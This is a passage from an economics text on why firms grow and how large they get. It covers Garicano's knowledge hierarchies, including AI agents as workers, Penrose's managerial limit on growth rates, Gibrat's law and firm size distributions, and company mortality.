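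Lucas's model has no separate term for communication. Easier communication can naturally be added by assuming that a manager's attention can cover more people, so that output per worker falls more slowly as the staff grows. If the power rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a manager with 10 per cent more talent than another runs a firm 2.6 times as large, and one with twice the talent runs a firm about a thousand times as large. The most talented managers take over more of the economy, and some of the others close their firms and become employees. As the power approaches 1, the best manager runs nearly everything.

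*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) describes Luis Garicano's 2000 model, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to somebody who knows more, much as in Knight's hierarchy. This saves training, because only a few people need to know how to deal with rare problems. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." But answering questions takes time, so each expert can help only a limited number of workers.

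Suppose an expert has 160 hours a month, each worker asks ten questions a month, and each question takes an hour to handle. The expert can then support sixteen workers. If better communication cuts the time per question to half an hour, the expert can support thirty-two. But the firm may now find it cheaper to train its workers less and let them ask more. If each asks sixteen questions a month, the expert can support only twenty.

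In Garicano's model, easier communication shifts knowledge upwards in this way, so workers decide less for themselves. Teams also get larger, unless the added questions use up all the time saved. But making knowledge itself easier to acquire, for example with a searchable manual, lets workers solve more problems without asking. Neither Lucas's model nor Garicano's includes the other effect of Coase's telephone, which also makes suppliers easier to deal with.

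Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's model, assuming that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. If the agents know about as much as the people who were workers before AI, the most knowledgeable experts switch to helping the AI with its problems. The remaining human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable experts, and firms get smaller. If the agents know as much as the experts did, people with little knowledge can ask the AI for help, and firms get larger. In both cases, firm size changes because AI changes which kind of knowledge is scarce.

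Lucas and Garicano explain how many people can share one talented manager or one expert, but not why an owner can't hire a second and set up another team just like the first. To grow this way, a firm still has to find the second manager, and she has to learn how the firm works before she can run part of it.

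## Penrose on the limit to the rate of growth

Edith Penrose, an American-born economist, put this learning at the centre of *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). According to Mahoney's *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, she saw a limit to a firm's rate of growth but none to its size, with which she was "only incidentally" concerned.

Penrose had no special interest in firms at first. Pitelis (2009), in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm'*, quotes her as saying that she joined a research project on the growth of firms at Johns Hopkins University partly because she had to earn some money. After nine months of reading and thinking, she concluded that the theory of the firm she had learned as a student did not help explain growth. She did her fieldwork at the Hercules Powder Company, an American maker of explosives and chemicals.

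### Why experienced managers are scarce

Penrose thought of a firm's managers as a team who know how the firm does things and what to expect of one another. Much of this knowledge is too complicated to write down. A firm may find a capable new manager in a few weeks, but she can't do the job of an experienced one until she has worked with the others for some time. Only people who already know the firm can teach her, and they have other work to do. The economist Robin Marris, who took up Penrose's idea in the 1960s, was reminded of his father's saying that army reinforcements needed time to learn each other's ways.

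A firm that expands too fast is likely to stagnate afterwards, which economists call the Penrose effect. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, attribute this to the limited time of experienced managers. Suppose a chain with twenty restaurants wants to open five more. Its experienced managers have to choose the sites, plan the openings and train the new restaurant managers while keeping the first twenty running. If the chain opened fifteen restaurants instead, the new managers would get less help and the old restaurants less attention. Fewer people would also be ready to plan the next round of openings, because the experienced managers would have less time to train them.

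The limit moves outwards as the firm grows. Once the five restaurants are open, nobody has to plan them any more, and their managers know the chain well enough to help train others. Penrose used the term "managerial services" for the work that such people can do for their firm. She thought that spare managerial services push a firm to expand again, because a manager's knowledge of one firm is worth more inside it than anywhere else. Managers notice something the firm isn't fully using and think "there ought to be some way in which I can use that" (from Penrose's book, quoted in Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*). In her article on Hercules, Penrose (1960) added that unused resources largely determine which direction a firm expands in.

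Kaldor had treated a firm's ability to coordinate as fixed, whereas Penrose thought it grows with experience. Her limit also differs from Williamson's control loss, which a large firm suffers every year whether or not it is growing. The problem Penrose described ends once the newcomers have learned their jobs, so a firm with 100,000 employees that stopped growing would soon no longer have it.

### A simple model

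A short calculation shows how this limits growth. Suppose a firm has M managers who each have a share u of their time free for teaching, and absorbing one new manager takes t years of an experienced manager's time. The managers have u·M years of teaching to give in any one year, so they can absorb at most u·M/t newcomers. Dividing by M gives the limit on growth:

growth per year ≤ u/t

If managers have a fifth of their time free and each newcomer takes two manager-years, u/t is 0.2/2, or 10 per cent a year. A firm with 50 managers could add five in a year, and one with 5,000 could add 500. If each manager keeps directing the same number of people, the whole firm can grow by 10 per cent a year. It would double in a little over seven years, with no ceiling on its size. The limit is the same percentage for small and large firms, which fits Gibrat's law.

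The result depends on how much of their time managers have free and how long newcomers take to learn, and firms don't publish either number. If managers had only a tenth of their time free, the limit would be 5 per cent a year and the firm would take fourteen years to double. If newcomers learned in half the time, the limit would be 20 per cent and doubling would take less than four years. If teaching took no time, as it might for a machine whose owner can copy it, this limit would disappear.

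If the firm with 50 managers hires ten in one year instead of five, they need twenty manager-years of teaching, and the firm has only ten a year to spare. Teaching all ten at once would take two years, and the firm couldn't take on anybody else in the second year. It would then have 60 experienced managers, about as many as if it had kept to the limit and absorbed 5 in the first year and an average of 5.5 in the second. The firm could instead take the extra ten manager-years out of the forty its managers usually spend running the business, but they would then neglect a quarter of their ordinary work.

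Most tests of Penrose's theory check whether a slow year follows a fast one. But a firm that always grows at its limit, say 10 per cent a year, never has a slow year. Growth slows only after a firm has exceeded its limit. A firm that teaches its newcomers better than another can also grow faster in both years. A comparison between firms may therefore show fast growth following fast growth, even if a Penrose limit constrains all of them.

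### Uzawa's cost of growing

The simple model has a sharp limit, but a real firm can usually grow a little faster than that if it accepts more mistakes and confusion. In 1969 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa modelled this as a cost that rises ever faster with the rate of growth, in an article since reprinted as *Time preference and the Penrose effect in a two-class model* (2010). He was building a theory of how a national economy grows and needed something to determine how much its firms invest.

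Let φ(g) be what a firm must spend per dollar of its capital to make that capital grow at rate g. If the firm had to pay only for the new machines, φ(g) would equal g. In Uzawa's model φ(g) curves upwards. Slow growth costs little more than the machines themselves, but each further percentage point costs more than the one before, because the firm's managers have less and less time to put the new equipment to good use.

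Suppose a firm with capital K earns a profit of r on each dollar of it, and its owners could earn a return of ρ elsewhere. If the firm grows at a steady rate g, below ρ, it is worth:

value = K·(r − φ(g))/(ρ − g)

Faster growth leaves less money for the owners now but makes later payments larger. The value is highest where φ′(g), the cost of a little more growth, equals the value of one more dollar of capital:

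φ′(g) = (r − φ(g))/(ρ − g)

The table uses invented figures for a firm with $100 million of capital and a yearly profit of $13 million before spending on growth. The owners could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, and φ(g) is g + 4g², a simple curve of the right shape.

| Growth per year | Cost of new assets | Extra cost of growing | Left for the owners in the first year | Value of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
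| 0% | $0 | $0 | $13.0 million | $130 million |
| 2.5% | $2.5 million | $0.25 million | $10.25 million | $137 million |
| 5% | $5.0 million | $1.0 million | $7.0 million | $140 million |
| 7.5% | $7.5 million | $2.25 million | $3.25 million | $130 million |

The firm should grow by 5 per cent a year. Growing by 7.5 per cent is possible but leaves the owners no better off than no growth at all. Without the extra cost, growing by 7.5 per cent would make the firm worth $220 million, and faster growth would benefit the owners even more. There is no best size, since a firm with a thousand times as much capital should also grow by 5 per cent, because every amount in the table would be a thousand times larger.

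Uzawa assumed the upward curve rather than measuring it. If φ(g) were g + 3g², the same firm would have no best growth rate below 10 per cent, the formula's upper limit, so whether such a rate exists depends on how steep the curve is. Lockett and colleagues report that the economist Paul Geroski doubted in 2005 that the costs of expanding were very high. He argued that, if such costs exist, there is little sign of them in the growth rates of actual companies.

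### Japanese firms in the United States

Tan and Mahoney looked for the Penrose effect among Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990. They had complete data for 118 investments by 92 firms. On average, an investment's American workforce grew by 186 per cent between its first and fourth years and by 47 per cent between its fourth and seventh. This slowdown is weak evidence for the Penrose effect, because a new factory starts with few employees and takes some years to reach its planned size.

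A better question is whether the investments that grew fastest at first grew more slowly than the others later. On average, they grew slightly faster, as one would expect if some firms were simply better at expanding. But faster early growth went with slower later growth among firms that sent few managers from Japan relative to the size of their first American operation, and among firms in industries whose sales were hard to predict. The advantage of fast starters was also smaller among younger firms, which had had less time to develop settled ways of working that they could teach to Americans.

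The result for managers from Japan is close to what Penrose's theory predicts. These managers already knew the company, so a subsidiary with more of them had more time for teaching. But a parent company may also send more managers where it plans to keep growing, and then they would be a sign of later growth without causing it. The result was also weaker when Tan and Mahoney tested all their conditions together. An even simpler explanation for unpredictable industries is that sales that shoot up in one period may drop in the next, and the firm would then need fewer workers however many managers it had.

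The findings in two earlier versions of their research differ somewhat. Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, found that fast growth reduced later growth in industries with strong trade unions, a lot of cross-border business, or know-how that is hard to write down. The last result fits Penrose well, since such know-how takes longer to teach. In the working paper, Tan and Mahoney (2003) also found that Japanese firms in general did not sustain high growth over two successive periods. This is compatible with the 2007 article's finding that fast starters stayed ahead, because nearly all firms may slow down while their order stays roughly the same.

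In *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, Gander (2010) used American employment statistics for 2003 to 2006 to test whether the number of managers grows faster than the firm. A firm that needs managers to work on the expansion itself, as well as to run the larger business, should add managers faster than other staff. Gander found strong support for this and took it as a sign of a managerial limit on growth. But large firms may need more managers per worker even when they aren't growing, for example because their work is harder to coordinate. That would be a disadvantage of size, which Penrose did not claim. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the share of managers falls again once growth stops.

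### Hiring teams, franchising and buying other firms

A firm might get around Penrose's limit by hiring five managers who have already worked together at a rival. They would have less to learn because they know each other, but they would still have to learn about the new firm. If this halved the teaching time in the simple model, the firm could grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 10. The firm could also let the five run a separate division and teach them nothing, but Penrose thought that a firm's experienced managers must "at least know and approve" its plans and operations. A division that headquarters leaves alone is close to being another firm, and would run into the problems of selective intervention.

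Franchising leaves much of the management to outsiders. A local restaurant owner, for example, pays to use a chain's name and methods, then hires and supervises the staff himself. Tan and Mahoney cite Thompson (1994) and Shane (1996), who found that American firms that franchised grew faster than those that opened their own outlets. This fits Penrose's theory, because franchising saves the chain's managers time. But franchisees also bring their own money, which could explain some of the faster growth. And if a firm includes only what it owns, much of the growth was in a network of small firms rather than in the chain itself.

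Buying a whole company may be the best way around the limit, because the firm gains managers who already know the business and each other. Penrose accepted that acquisitions could help a firm enter a new field, but she pointed out that somebody has to combine the two firms' accounts, pay scales and policies. Economists who study firm growth distinguish acquisitive growth, the employees a firm gains by buying other firms, from organic growth, which is all its other growth.

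Lockett and colleagues studied Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. They expected acquisitions to increase later organic growth, because the new people and knowledge would open up opportunities that the buyer could not have found alone. The results supported this. Organic growth in one year was also associated with less organic growth in the next. In 2011 they published a fuller version of the study with Girma, based on 11,525 firms.

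*Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated that analysis with 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. Both studies compared each firm with itself in other years and adjusted for its size and age. The coefficients below relate each kind of growth to organic growth in the following year.

| | Sweden, 1987–1996 | Netherlands, 2011–2019 |
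|---|---|---|
| Earlier organic growth | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Earlier acquisitive growth | +0.092 | −0.013 |

If a Dutch firm's organic growth was ten percentage points higher in one year, it was about 4.4 points lower in the next. In Sweden, it was about one point lower. The two studies' results for acquisitions differ in direction. Both studies measured acquisitive growth by the logarithm of the number of employees acquired. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues calculate that a roughly 10 per cent increase in that number lowered later organic growth by 0.09 percentage points in the Netherlands but raised it by 0.84 points in Sweden.

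They suspect that the Dutch firms were worse than the Swedish ones at absorbing the companies they bought. The typical Dutch firm had about 13 employees, compared with 42 in Sweden, and the harm from an acquisition was about eleven times as large for the smaller half of the Dutch firms as for the larger half. Dutch firms also grew organically in 89 per cent of the years in which they made an acquisition, compared with 42 per cent in Sweden. A manager who is hiring new staff has less time for people who have just arrived from another company.

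The Dutch results look better for acquisitions after the first year. Firms grew faster organically two, three and four years after an acquisition, which makes sense if combining two firms takes a year or so of managers' time and the benefits come later. Redundancies could produce part of the same pattern even if managers had plenty of time. If a firm buys a company of 20 people and dismisses four of them the next year because it already has a bookkeeper and a sales office, those dismissals count as negative organic growth in that year but not in later ones.

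Neither study shows that acquisitions remove Penrose's limit. Even the Swedish result shows only that buying a firm helps, and the buyer has to find another firm to get that help again.

### Other reasons for a slow year after a fast one

Regression to the mean might explain much of both countries' results for organic growth, because a more ordinary year is likely to follow an unusually good one. Comparing a firm with its own average makes this problem worse. Suppose growth is pure luck, like rolling a die five times. If the first roll is above the average of the five, the other four must on average be below it. So a researcher who compares each roll with that average will find that low rolls tend to follow high ones, even though no roll affects the next.

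If growth were purely random, the expected coefficient in such a comparison would be −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of years of growth figures for each firm. The Swedish study had about nine years, which gives −0.13. Its actual result was −0.096, so chance alone could explain it. The Dutch study could compare about four pairs of successive years per firm, for which chance would give roughly −0.24. Its actual result was much more negative, at −0.440. These figures are only a rough guide, because both studies also adjusted for size and age, which changes the coefficient expected from chance. But they suggest that the two countries' results differ partly because the Dutch records are shorter.

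Small ups and downs in staffing add to the problem. If someone leaves a 13-person firm in December and her replacement starts in January, the firm shrinks by 8 per cent in one year and grows by about as much in the next. If all growth were temporary in this way, the coefficient would be −0.5 even without comparing firms with their own averages. Such changes matter more in small firms, which may be why the Dutch coefficient was −0.498 for the smaller half of firms and −0.299 for the larger half. Penrose's theory could also explain that difference, because a very small firm may have only one person who can teach others.

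Another weakness of the early Swedish analysis was its sample. Lockett and colleagues included only the 6,433 firms that were larger at the end of the period than at the start, because Penrose's theory is about growing firms. A firm that shrank badly in one year could enter this sample only if it grew enough in other years to end up larger. Bad and good years therefore follow each other more often in the sample than they would among all firms.

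Even a real slowdown may not come from a shortage of managers. Lockett and colleagues argue that a growing firm first takes the easy opportunities close to its existing business and then has to look further afield, where it knows less. They think this may matter more than the cost of training. Penrose had assumed that a firm would find plenty of opportunities in the world outside, which was a fair description of manufacturing in the 1950s but is a poor one of many industries now. The Oxford economist P. W. S. Andrews complained in 1961 that a theory of growth ought to include the firm's economic environment.

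Separating these explanations would require measuring how much free time managers have and how long newcomers take to learn. Tan and Mahoney came closest by counting the managers sent from Japan. If there is a limit, it clearly differs a lot between firms. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found more than 16,000 Dutch firms whose staff or sales had grown by an average of at least 20 per cent a year for three years, or at least 73 per cent in total. These firms gained more from acquisitions than other firms did, but their organic growth tended to slow after a fast year, and this tendency was almost as strong as in other firms.

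## Gibrat's law and the distribution of firm sizes

A limit on the rate of growth, like Penrose's, allows firms to reach any size, so it doesn't explain why a few firms employ hundreds of thousands of people while most employ fewer than ten. Gibrat attributed this to luck. He found that the sizes of French industrial firms roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of their sizes followed a bell curve. Such a distribution would arise if firms followed Gibrat's law, under which a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size.

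The American economist Herbert Simon took up the idea in the 1950s. Textbooks explained firm size with a U-shaped cost curve, on which cost per unit is lowest at one best size. Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, recalls that Simon harshly attacked this explanation because models of random growth matched real firm sizes very well without including prices or profits. Random growth can still have causes. A firm may have a good year because of a popular product and a bad one because it lost a contract. The models only assume that such events change small and large firms by the same percentages.

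### From random growth to a lognormal distribution

Suppose many firms start with 100 employees, and each year every firm has an even chance of growing by 25 per cent or shrinking by 20 per cent. One good year and one bad year cancel out, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so a firm with five of each is back at 100 employees after ten years. About one firm in a thousand has ten good years in a row and reaches 931 employees, and about as many have ten bad years and end up with 11. The luckiest firms gain 831 employees while the unluckiest lose only 89, because each rise applies to a firm that earlier rises have already enlarged.

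More generally, let S₀ be a firm's size at the start and g₁, g₂ and so on its growth in each year. Its size after t years is:

Sₜ = S₀·(1 + g₁)·(1 + g₂)·…·(1 + gₜ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Sₜ = ln S₀ + ln(1 + g₁) + ln(1 + g₂) + … + ln(1 + gₜ)

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random numbers approximately follows a bell curve, even if the separate numbers don't. If each yearly term has mean m and standard deviation σ, then ln Sₜ approximately follows a bell curve with mean ln S₀ + m·t and standard deviation σ√t, so firm sizes are approximately lognormal. A firm z standard deviations above the mean of this curve is e^(zσ√t) times as large as the median firm.

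If σ is 20 per cent, σ√t after 50 years is 0.2 × 7.07, or 1.41. A firm at the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, so it is e^(2.33 × 1.41), or about 27, times as large as the median firm, even though all the firms started at the same size and it never had an advantage.

| Years of random growth | Firm at the top 1% mark, compared with the median firm | Share of all employees who work for the largest 1% of firms |
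|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times as large | 5% |
| 50 | 27 times | 18% |
| 100 | 105 times | 37% |
| 200 | 720 times | 69% |
| 400 | 11,000 times | 95% |

A lognormal distribution of firm sizes doesn't prove that growth is random. Guerzoni, Riso and Vivarelli (2024) point out in *Was Robert Gibrat right?* that the same distribution could arise if a small group of large firms lasted for a long time while many small firms opened and closed.

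### What stops the sizes from spreading

The table also shows why random growth alone can't answer Coase's question. Under Gibrat's law, firm sizes keep spreading forever, and eventually one firm would employ nearly everybody.

Real firm sizes have not spread in this way. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (*On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, 2018) fitted lognormal distributions to the sizes of American firms. The standard deviation of log size was 1.81 in 1982 and 1.80 in 2012. Thirty years of random growth with an annual σ of 20 per cent should have raised it to about 2.1, so something must have offset the spreading.

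The Polish economist Michał Kalecki suggested in 1945 that large firms grow more slowly. Suppose a firm's growth falls by b for each unit by which the logarithm of its size rises. The variance of log size, v, then stops changing when the amount that random growth adds each year equals the amount that slower growth of large firms takes away:

v = σ²/(1 − (1 − b)²)

If σ is 20 per cent, b needs to be only about 0.006 to keep the standard deviation at 1.8. A firm twice the size of another would then grow about 0.4 percentage points more slowly each year.

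Simon kept Gibrat's law for existing firms but let new firms enter. These start at the smallest size and account for a fixed share of the economy's growth, while existing firms divide the rest in proportion to their size. The resulting distribution has a Pareto tail, in which the share of firms larger than s falls as a power of s. If new firms account for a share a of growth, the power is 1/(1 − a), or 1.11 when that share is 10 per cent. A lower power means more very large firms.

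In a 1999 study of cities, the economist Xavier Gabaix showed that a lower bound on size can also produce a stable Pareto tail. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that he required growth to be independent of size and to have the same mean and variance for all cities. The table below shows how this works for firms. Each year 10 per cent of firms double in size and 20 per cent halve, except that a firm with one employee cannot get smaller.

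| Employees | Number of firms | Firms that double each year | Firms that halve each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 800 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |

Every year 800 firms grow from one employee to two, and 800 shrink from two to one. If the table continues to larger sizes, the same balance holds between every two neighbouring rows, so the number of firms of each size stays the same even as individual firms grow and shrink. Each doubling in size halves the number of firms, so the distribution is a power law with an exponent of one, known as Zipf's law.

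These chances of doubling and halving leave a firm's expected size unchanged, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If doubling were rarer, large firms would be scarcer and the power would be above one. In practice, the power has to be slightly above one because the smallest firms cannot shrink, so the others must shrink a little on average to compensate. Gabaix's argument gives a power of 1/(1 − smallest size/average size). If the smallest firm has one employee and the average firm has 20, the power is 1.05. Steady growth combined with random closure can also produce a Pareto tail.

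Models like these can reproduce the distribution of firm sizes without describing how firms actually grow. In *Firm Sizes*, Axtell concluded that one widely used family of these models produces fluctuations quite unlike those of real firms, and called the models "fables of firm growth". In *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions*, Axtell and Guerrero proposed another model that doesn't need a best firm size. Workers move between firms, so one firm gains an employee when another loses one. If the moves favour larger firms, the sizes approach a Zipf distribution.

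### The dispute over the giants

In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used 1997 census figures covering about 4.8 million American firms with employees. Earlier researchers had often used data on listed companies, which leave out most small firms. He sorted the firms into size classes, each with an upper limit three times that of the class below. In a Zipf distribution the exponent is one, so each class should contain about a third as many firms as the class below. There were 14,903 firms with 365 to 1,093 employees, and 4,909, 1,657 and 610 in the next three classes. Axtell estimated the exponent at 1.008 in the manuscript he submitted and at 1.059 in the published article. He also got values close to one when he measured size by revenue or included 15.5 million businesses without employees.

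A Zipf distribution fit the largest and smallest firms less well. There were 48 firms with 88,574 to 265,720 employees but only six in the next larger size class, where a Zipf distribution would have about 16. Fewer firms had one employee than had two to four, whereas a Zipf distribution would have more firms with one. Axtell left out about 720,000 firms that had no employees in March 1997 but did business that year, and some of them may belong in the smallest class.

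Kondo and colleagues repeated Axtell's calculation on confidential census records of individual firms and got almost the same answer, so the disagreement is about the method. Axtell fitted a straight line through 13 points, one for each size class, so a class with six firms counted as much as one with over a million. Kondo and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed sizes of all the firms most probable. The best Pareto distribution for the whole sample had a power of about 0.6, but a lognormal distribution fitted much better.

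They also refitted both distributions to only the firms above a minimum size, using a range of cutoffs. The Pareto fit better at cutoffs from 25 to 200 employees, neither was clearly better at 300, and the lognormal fit better from 400 to 10,000. The estimated power also changed with the cutoff, from 1.01 at 1,000 employees to 1.23 at 10,000, whereas a true Pareto distribution would give about the same power at every cutoff.

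A distribution can fit better by this method and still be badly wrong about the few giant firms, because more than half of the firms have fewer than five employees and it can match those closely. Kondo and colleagues therefore calculated how much employment each distribution implies for firms with at least 10,000 employees.

| 1997 | Share of employees in firms with at least 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Actual American firms | 24.7% |
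| Pareto with Axtell's power of 1.06 | 36.6% |
| Pareto with the best power for all firms, about 0.6 | 99.9% |
| Lognormal fitted to all firms | 0.2% |
| Mixture of lognormal and Pareto firms | 93.2% |
| Lognormal multiplied by Pareto | 15.6% |

The mixture, in which some firms follow one distribution and some the other, fitted the number of firms of each size best, but it puts nearly all workers in a few impossibly large firms. In the last row, each firm's size is the product of a lognormal number and a Pareto number, which might represent its productivity and the demand for its product. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023) prefer this version in *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*. Its Pareto part has a power of about 1.25, and the product keeps a Pareto tail because, as *Sorting along Business Cycles* (2026) explains, the lognormal part thins out faster. This version puts too few workers in giant firms,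 while Axtell's distribution puts too many, though its error is only slightly larger.

Whether firm sizes follow a lognormal or a Zipf distribution matters to economists who study recessions. In 2011 Gabaix argued that a bad year at a few giant firms could noticeably affect the whole economy. If sizes are lognormal and firms have good and bad years independently, yearly swings in employment are a tenth as large in an economy with 5 million firms as in one with 50,000. If sizes instead follow a Zipf distribution, the swings are about 30 per cent smaller in the larger economy, because the largest firms still dominate the total.

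The sizes of French firms fit neither a lognormal nor a Pareto distribution. Bee, Riccaboni and Schiavo (2017) examined the revenues of 2.2 million of them in *Where Gibrat meets Zipf*. At most about 3,500 of the largest firms appeared to form a Pareto tail, but samples drawn from a lognormal distribution often appeared to have one just as long. The lognormal described small single-product firms well. Among firms that exported many products to many countries, the upper tail came close to Zipf's law. This fits Coase's observation that a firm can keep growing by adding products.

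Random growth can produce either a lognormal distribution or a Pareto tail, so settling which one better fits firm sizes would not show whether firms have a best size. Answering that question requires evidence on how firms of different sizes grow.

### Tests of the law

Early tests mostly supported Gibrat's law, but they covered only large companies, such as those on the London Stock Exchange or in the Fortune 500. Guerzoni and colleagues identify Edwin Mansfield's 1962 study of the American steel, petroleum and tyre industries as the turning point. In most of his comparisons, smaller firms grew faster.

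Comparisons of growth between small and large firms can mislead if they include only firms that survive. Suppose half of all ten-person firms grow by 30 per cent and half shrink by 30 per cent, and half of the shrinking ones then close. The survivors have grown by 10 per cent on average, although the average was zero before the closures. If larger firms grow and shrink at the same rates but none of them close, they will seem to grow more slowly than the small firms.

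In 1987 Bronwyn Hall corrected for this in a study of 1,778 American manufacturers, and still found that smaller firms grew faster. The same year, David Evans studied 42,339 firms and found that growth fell with size in 89 of 100 manufacturing industries. A likely reason is that many new firms start too small for their costs to be competitive, and have to grow quickly to survive. If so, the pattern reflects a disadvantage of being too small and doesn't show that firms can be too large. Hart and Oulton's 1996 study of 87,109 British companies supports this reading. Small companies grew faster on average, but among the larger ones there was no significant relationship between size and growth.

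The result also depends on the industry. In *When is Gibrat's law a law?*, Daunfeldt and Elert (2013) studied all Swedish limited companies from 1998 to 2004. Small firms grew faster than large ones across all industries combined, but when Daunfeldt and Elert tested each industry separately, they confirmed the law about as often as they rejected it. But a single industry has fewer firms, so a real difference in growth is easier to miss.

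Guerzoni and colleagues followed all 1,720 Italian manufacturing firms founded in 2009 that had at least one employee. By 2020, 688 were left. In 2010, a firm with twice as many employees as another grew about 11 percentage points more slowly. By 2016 the difference had fallen to 1.6 points, and from 2017 it was no longer statistically significant. Over the whole period, small firms grew faster even when each closure was counted as a loss of 100 per cent.

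The study concludes that Gibrat's law holds once competition has removed the less efficient firms. The change in 2017 is less sharp than it sounds, because the estimated difference was larger than in 2016 and only its precision fell. The difference did stay close to zero over the next three years, but the surviving firms were also getting older, and the study can't separate the effect of age from that of competition.

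*Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026), a physics preprint, makes a stronger claim for the law. It reports that American census data show employment expanding and contracting at rates of about 10 per cent a year in firms of every size. But these rates are averages for whole size classes, so they can hide large differences between firms of the same size.

Strictly, Gibrat's law also requires growth to vary equally in small and large firms, which it clearly does not. If a chain consisted of 100 independent shops, each with a standard deviation of 20 per cent in its yearly growth, the chain's standard deviation would be only 2 per cent, because good and bad years would mostly cancel out. In 1996 the physicist Eugene Stanley and his co-authors reported that growth does vary less in larger American companies, but that the variation falls much more slowly with size than it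 would if their parts were independent. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) calls the slow decline a crucial finding, because it means that giant firms still have large swings in growth. If the variation fell with size to the power 0.2, for example, a firm 10,000 times as large as another would vary about a sixth as much, rather than the hundredth expected with independent parts. The parts of a large firm evidently tend to do well or badly together, perhaps because they share a brand or a head office.

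### What this means for a best size

If all firms had the same best size and moved towards it at a reasonable speed, their growth would depend strongly on their size. If each firm closed a tenth of the gap in log size every year, a firm ten times too large would shrink by about a fifth in a year. Even if yearly growth also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a firm at the top 1 per cent mark would be only about three times as large as the median. In the United States in 1997, the median firm had fewer than five employees, while a firm at the top 1 per cent mark had more than 100. Some of this difference exists because a steelworks needs more people than a hairdresser, but even within industries, larger firms don't move towards a common size this quickly.

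A weak tendency for larger firms to grow more slowly is much harder to rule out. In Kalecki's explanation, firms need to grow only 0.4 percentage points more slowly for each doubling in size. The Italian study could not have detected this, since even its most precise estimates for the later years had a margin of error of about one point either way. Yet a firm a thousand times as large as another would grow about 4 points more slowly each year.

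Gibrat's law is also compatible with a best size that differs between firms and changes over time. For example, a restaurant's best number of staff might depend on its cook, its street and current fashions. If these change the best number by random percentages each year, and owners hire or dismiss people to match, growth will not depend on size even though every restaurant is always at its best size. Lucas, whose model gives each manager a different best size, saw no conflict between that model and Gibrat's law. To test whether firms have a best size, an economist would need to find firms whose size changed for a reason unrelated to it, such as a court order to split up, and see whether they returned to their old size.

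The growth of ordinary firms also cannot reveal a limit that applies only to giants. On Williamson's account, for example, loss of control might not stop growth until a firm has tens or hundreds of thousands of employees. Only six American firms had more than 265,720 employees in 1997, too few for a reliable test. If such a limit exists, it seems to have risen since then. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen, 2026) cites an estimate by Cao and co-authors that the power in the size distribution of the largest 1 per cent of American firms fell from 1.17 in 1995 to 0.99 in 2014, which means that giants became more common relative to other large firms. In a sample of 33 mostly wealthy countries, Chen found a similar decline as economies grew richer.

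## Firm failure as a limit on size

A firm that kept growing by the same percentage every year would eventually employ everybody. Some researchers think the main reason this doesn't happen is that firms fail first. Marshall suggested a version of this idea, pointing to the decline of founding families. A group at the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre that studies complex systems, has since measured how long companies last.

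### How long listed companies last

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies that were listed in North America at some time between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's hazard rate, its chance of ceasing to exist within the next year, is roughly the same at any age, and that half of any group of companies is gone after about ten years. Hamilton told the Santa Fe Institute's news service that it makes no difference "if you're selling bananas, airplanes, or whatever" (*Company mortality*, 2015).

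If the hazard rate is always d, the share of companies left after t years is:

S(t) = e^(−d·t)

Half of the companies are left when t = ln 2/d, so a half-life of ten years means that d is 0.693/10, or about 7 per cent a year. After fifty years, or five half-lives, about 3 per cent would be left.

The half-life is hard to measure because many companies were still alive when the records ended in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out gives a half-life of 7.0 years, which is too short because it drops the longest-lived companies. Daepp and colleagues also used survival analysis, which counts each company for as long as the records cover it. Suppose 7 of 100 companies die in their first year, and the records of 10 others then end. If 6 of the remaining 83 die in the second year, the estimated share that survives two years is 0.93 × 77/83, or 86 per cent. Methods that include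 the surviving companies gave half-lives of 10.5 to 11.9 years.

The hazard rate looks less constant among old companies. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their estimates levels off when 92.5 per cent of companies have died. It leaves about 10 per cent alive after 50 years, whereas a constant hazard rate of 7 per cent a year would leave 3 per cent. Part of this difference may come from faulty records, since the database shows almost no deaths in its first twenty years. But the curve for 1975 onwards levels off even sooner, leaving 29 per cent alive after 30 years, compared with 12 per cent at the constant rate. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that more firms may live extremely long than a constant hazard rate would suggest.

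A few firms outside the database have lasted far longer than a constant failure rate would predict. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. If firms had a half-life of ten years, a firm's chance of lasting that long would be about one in 10⁴³.

### What counts as death

In this study, a company's birth is the year it first reports sales in the database, and its death is the year it stops. A company that opened in 1900 and went public in 1980 would normally count as born in 1980. It would count as dead if another company bought it, even if all its factories kept running.

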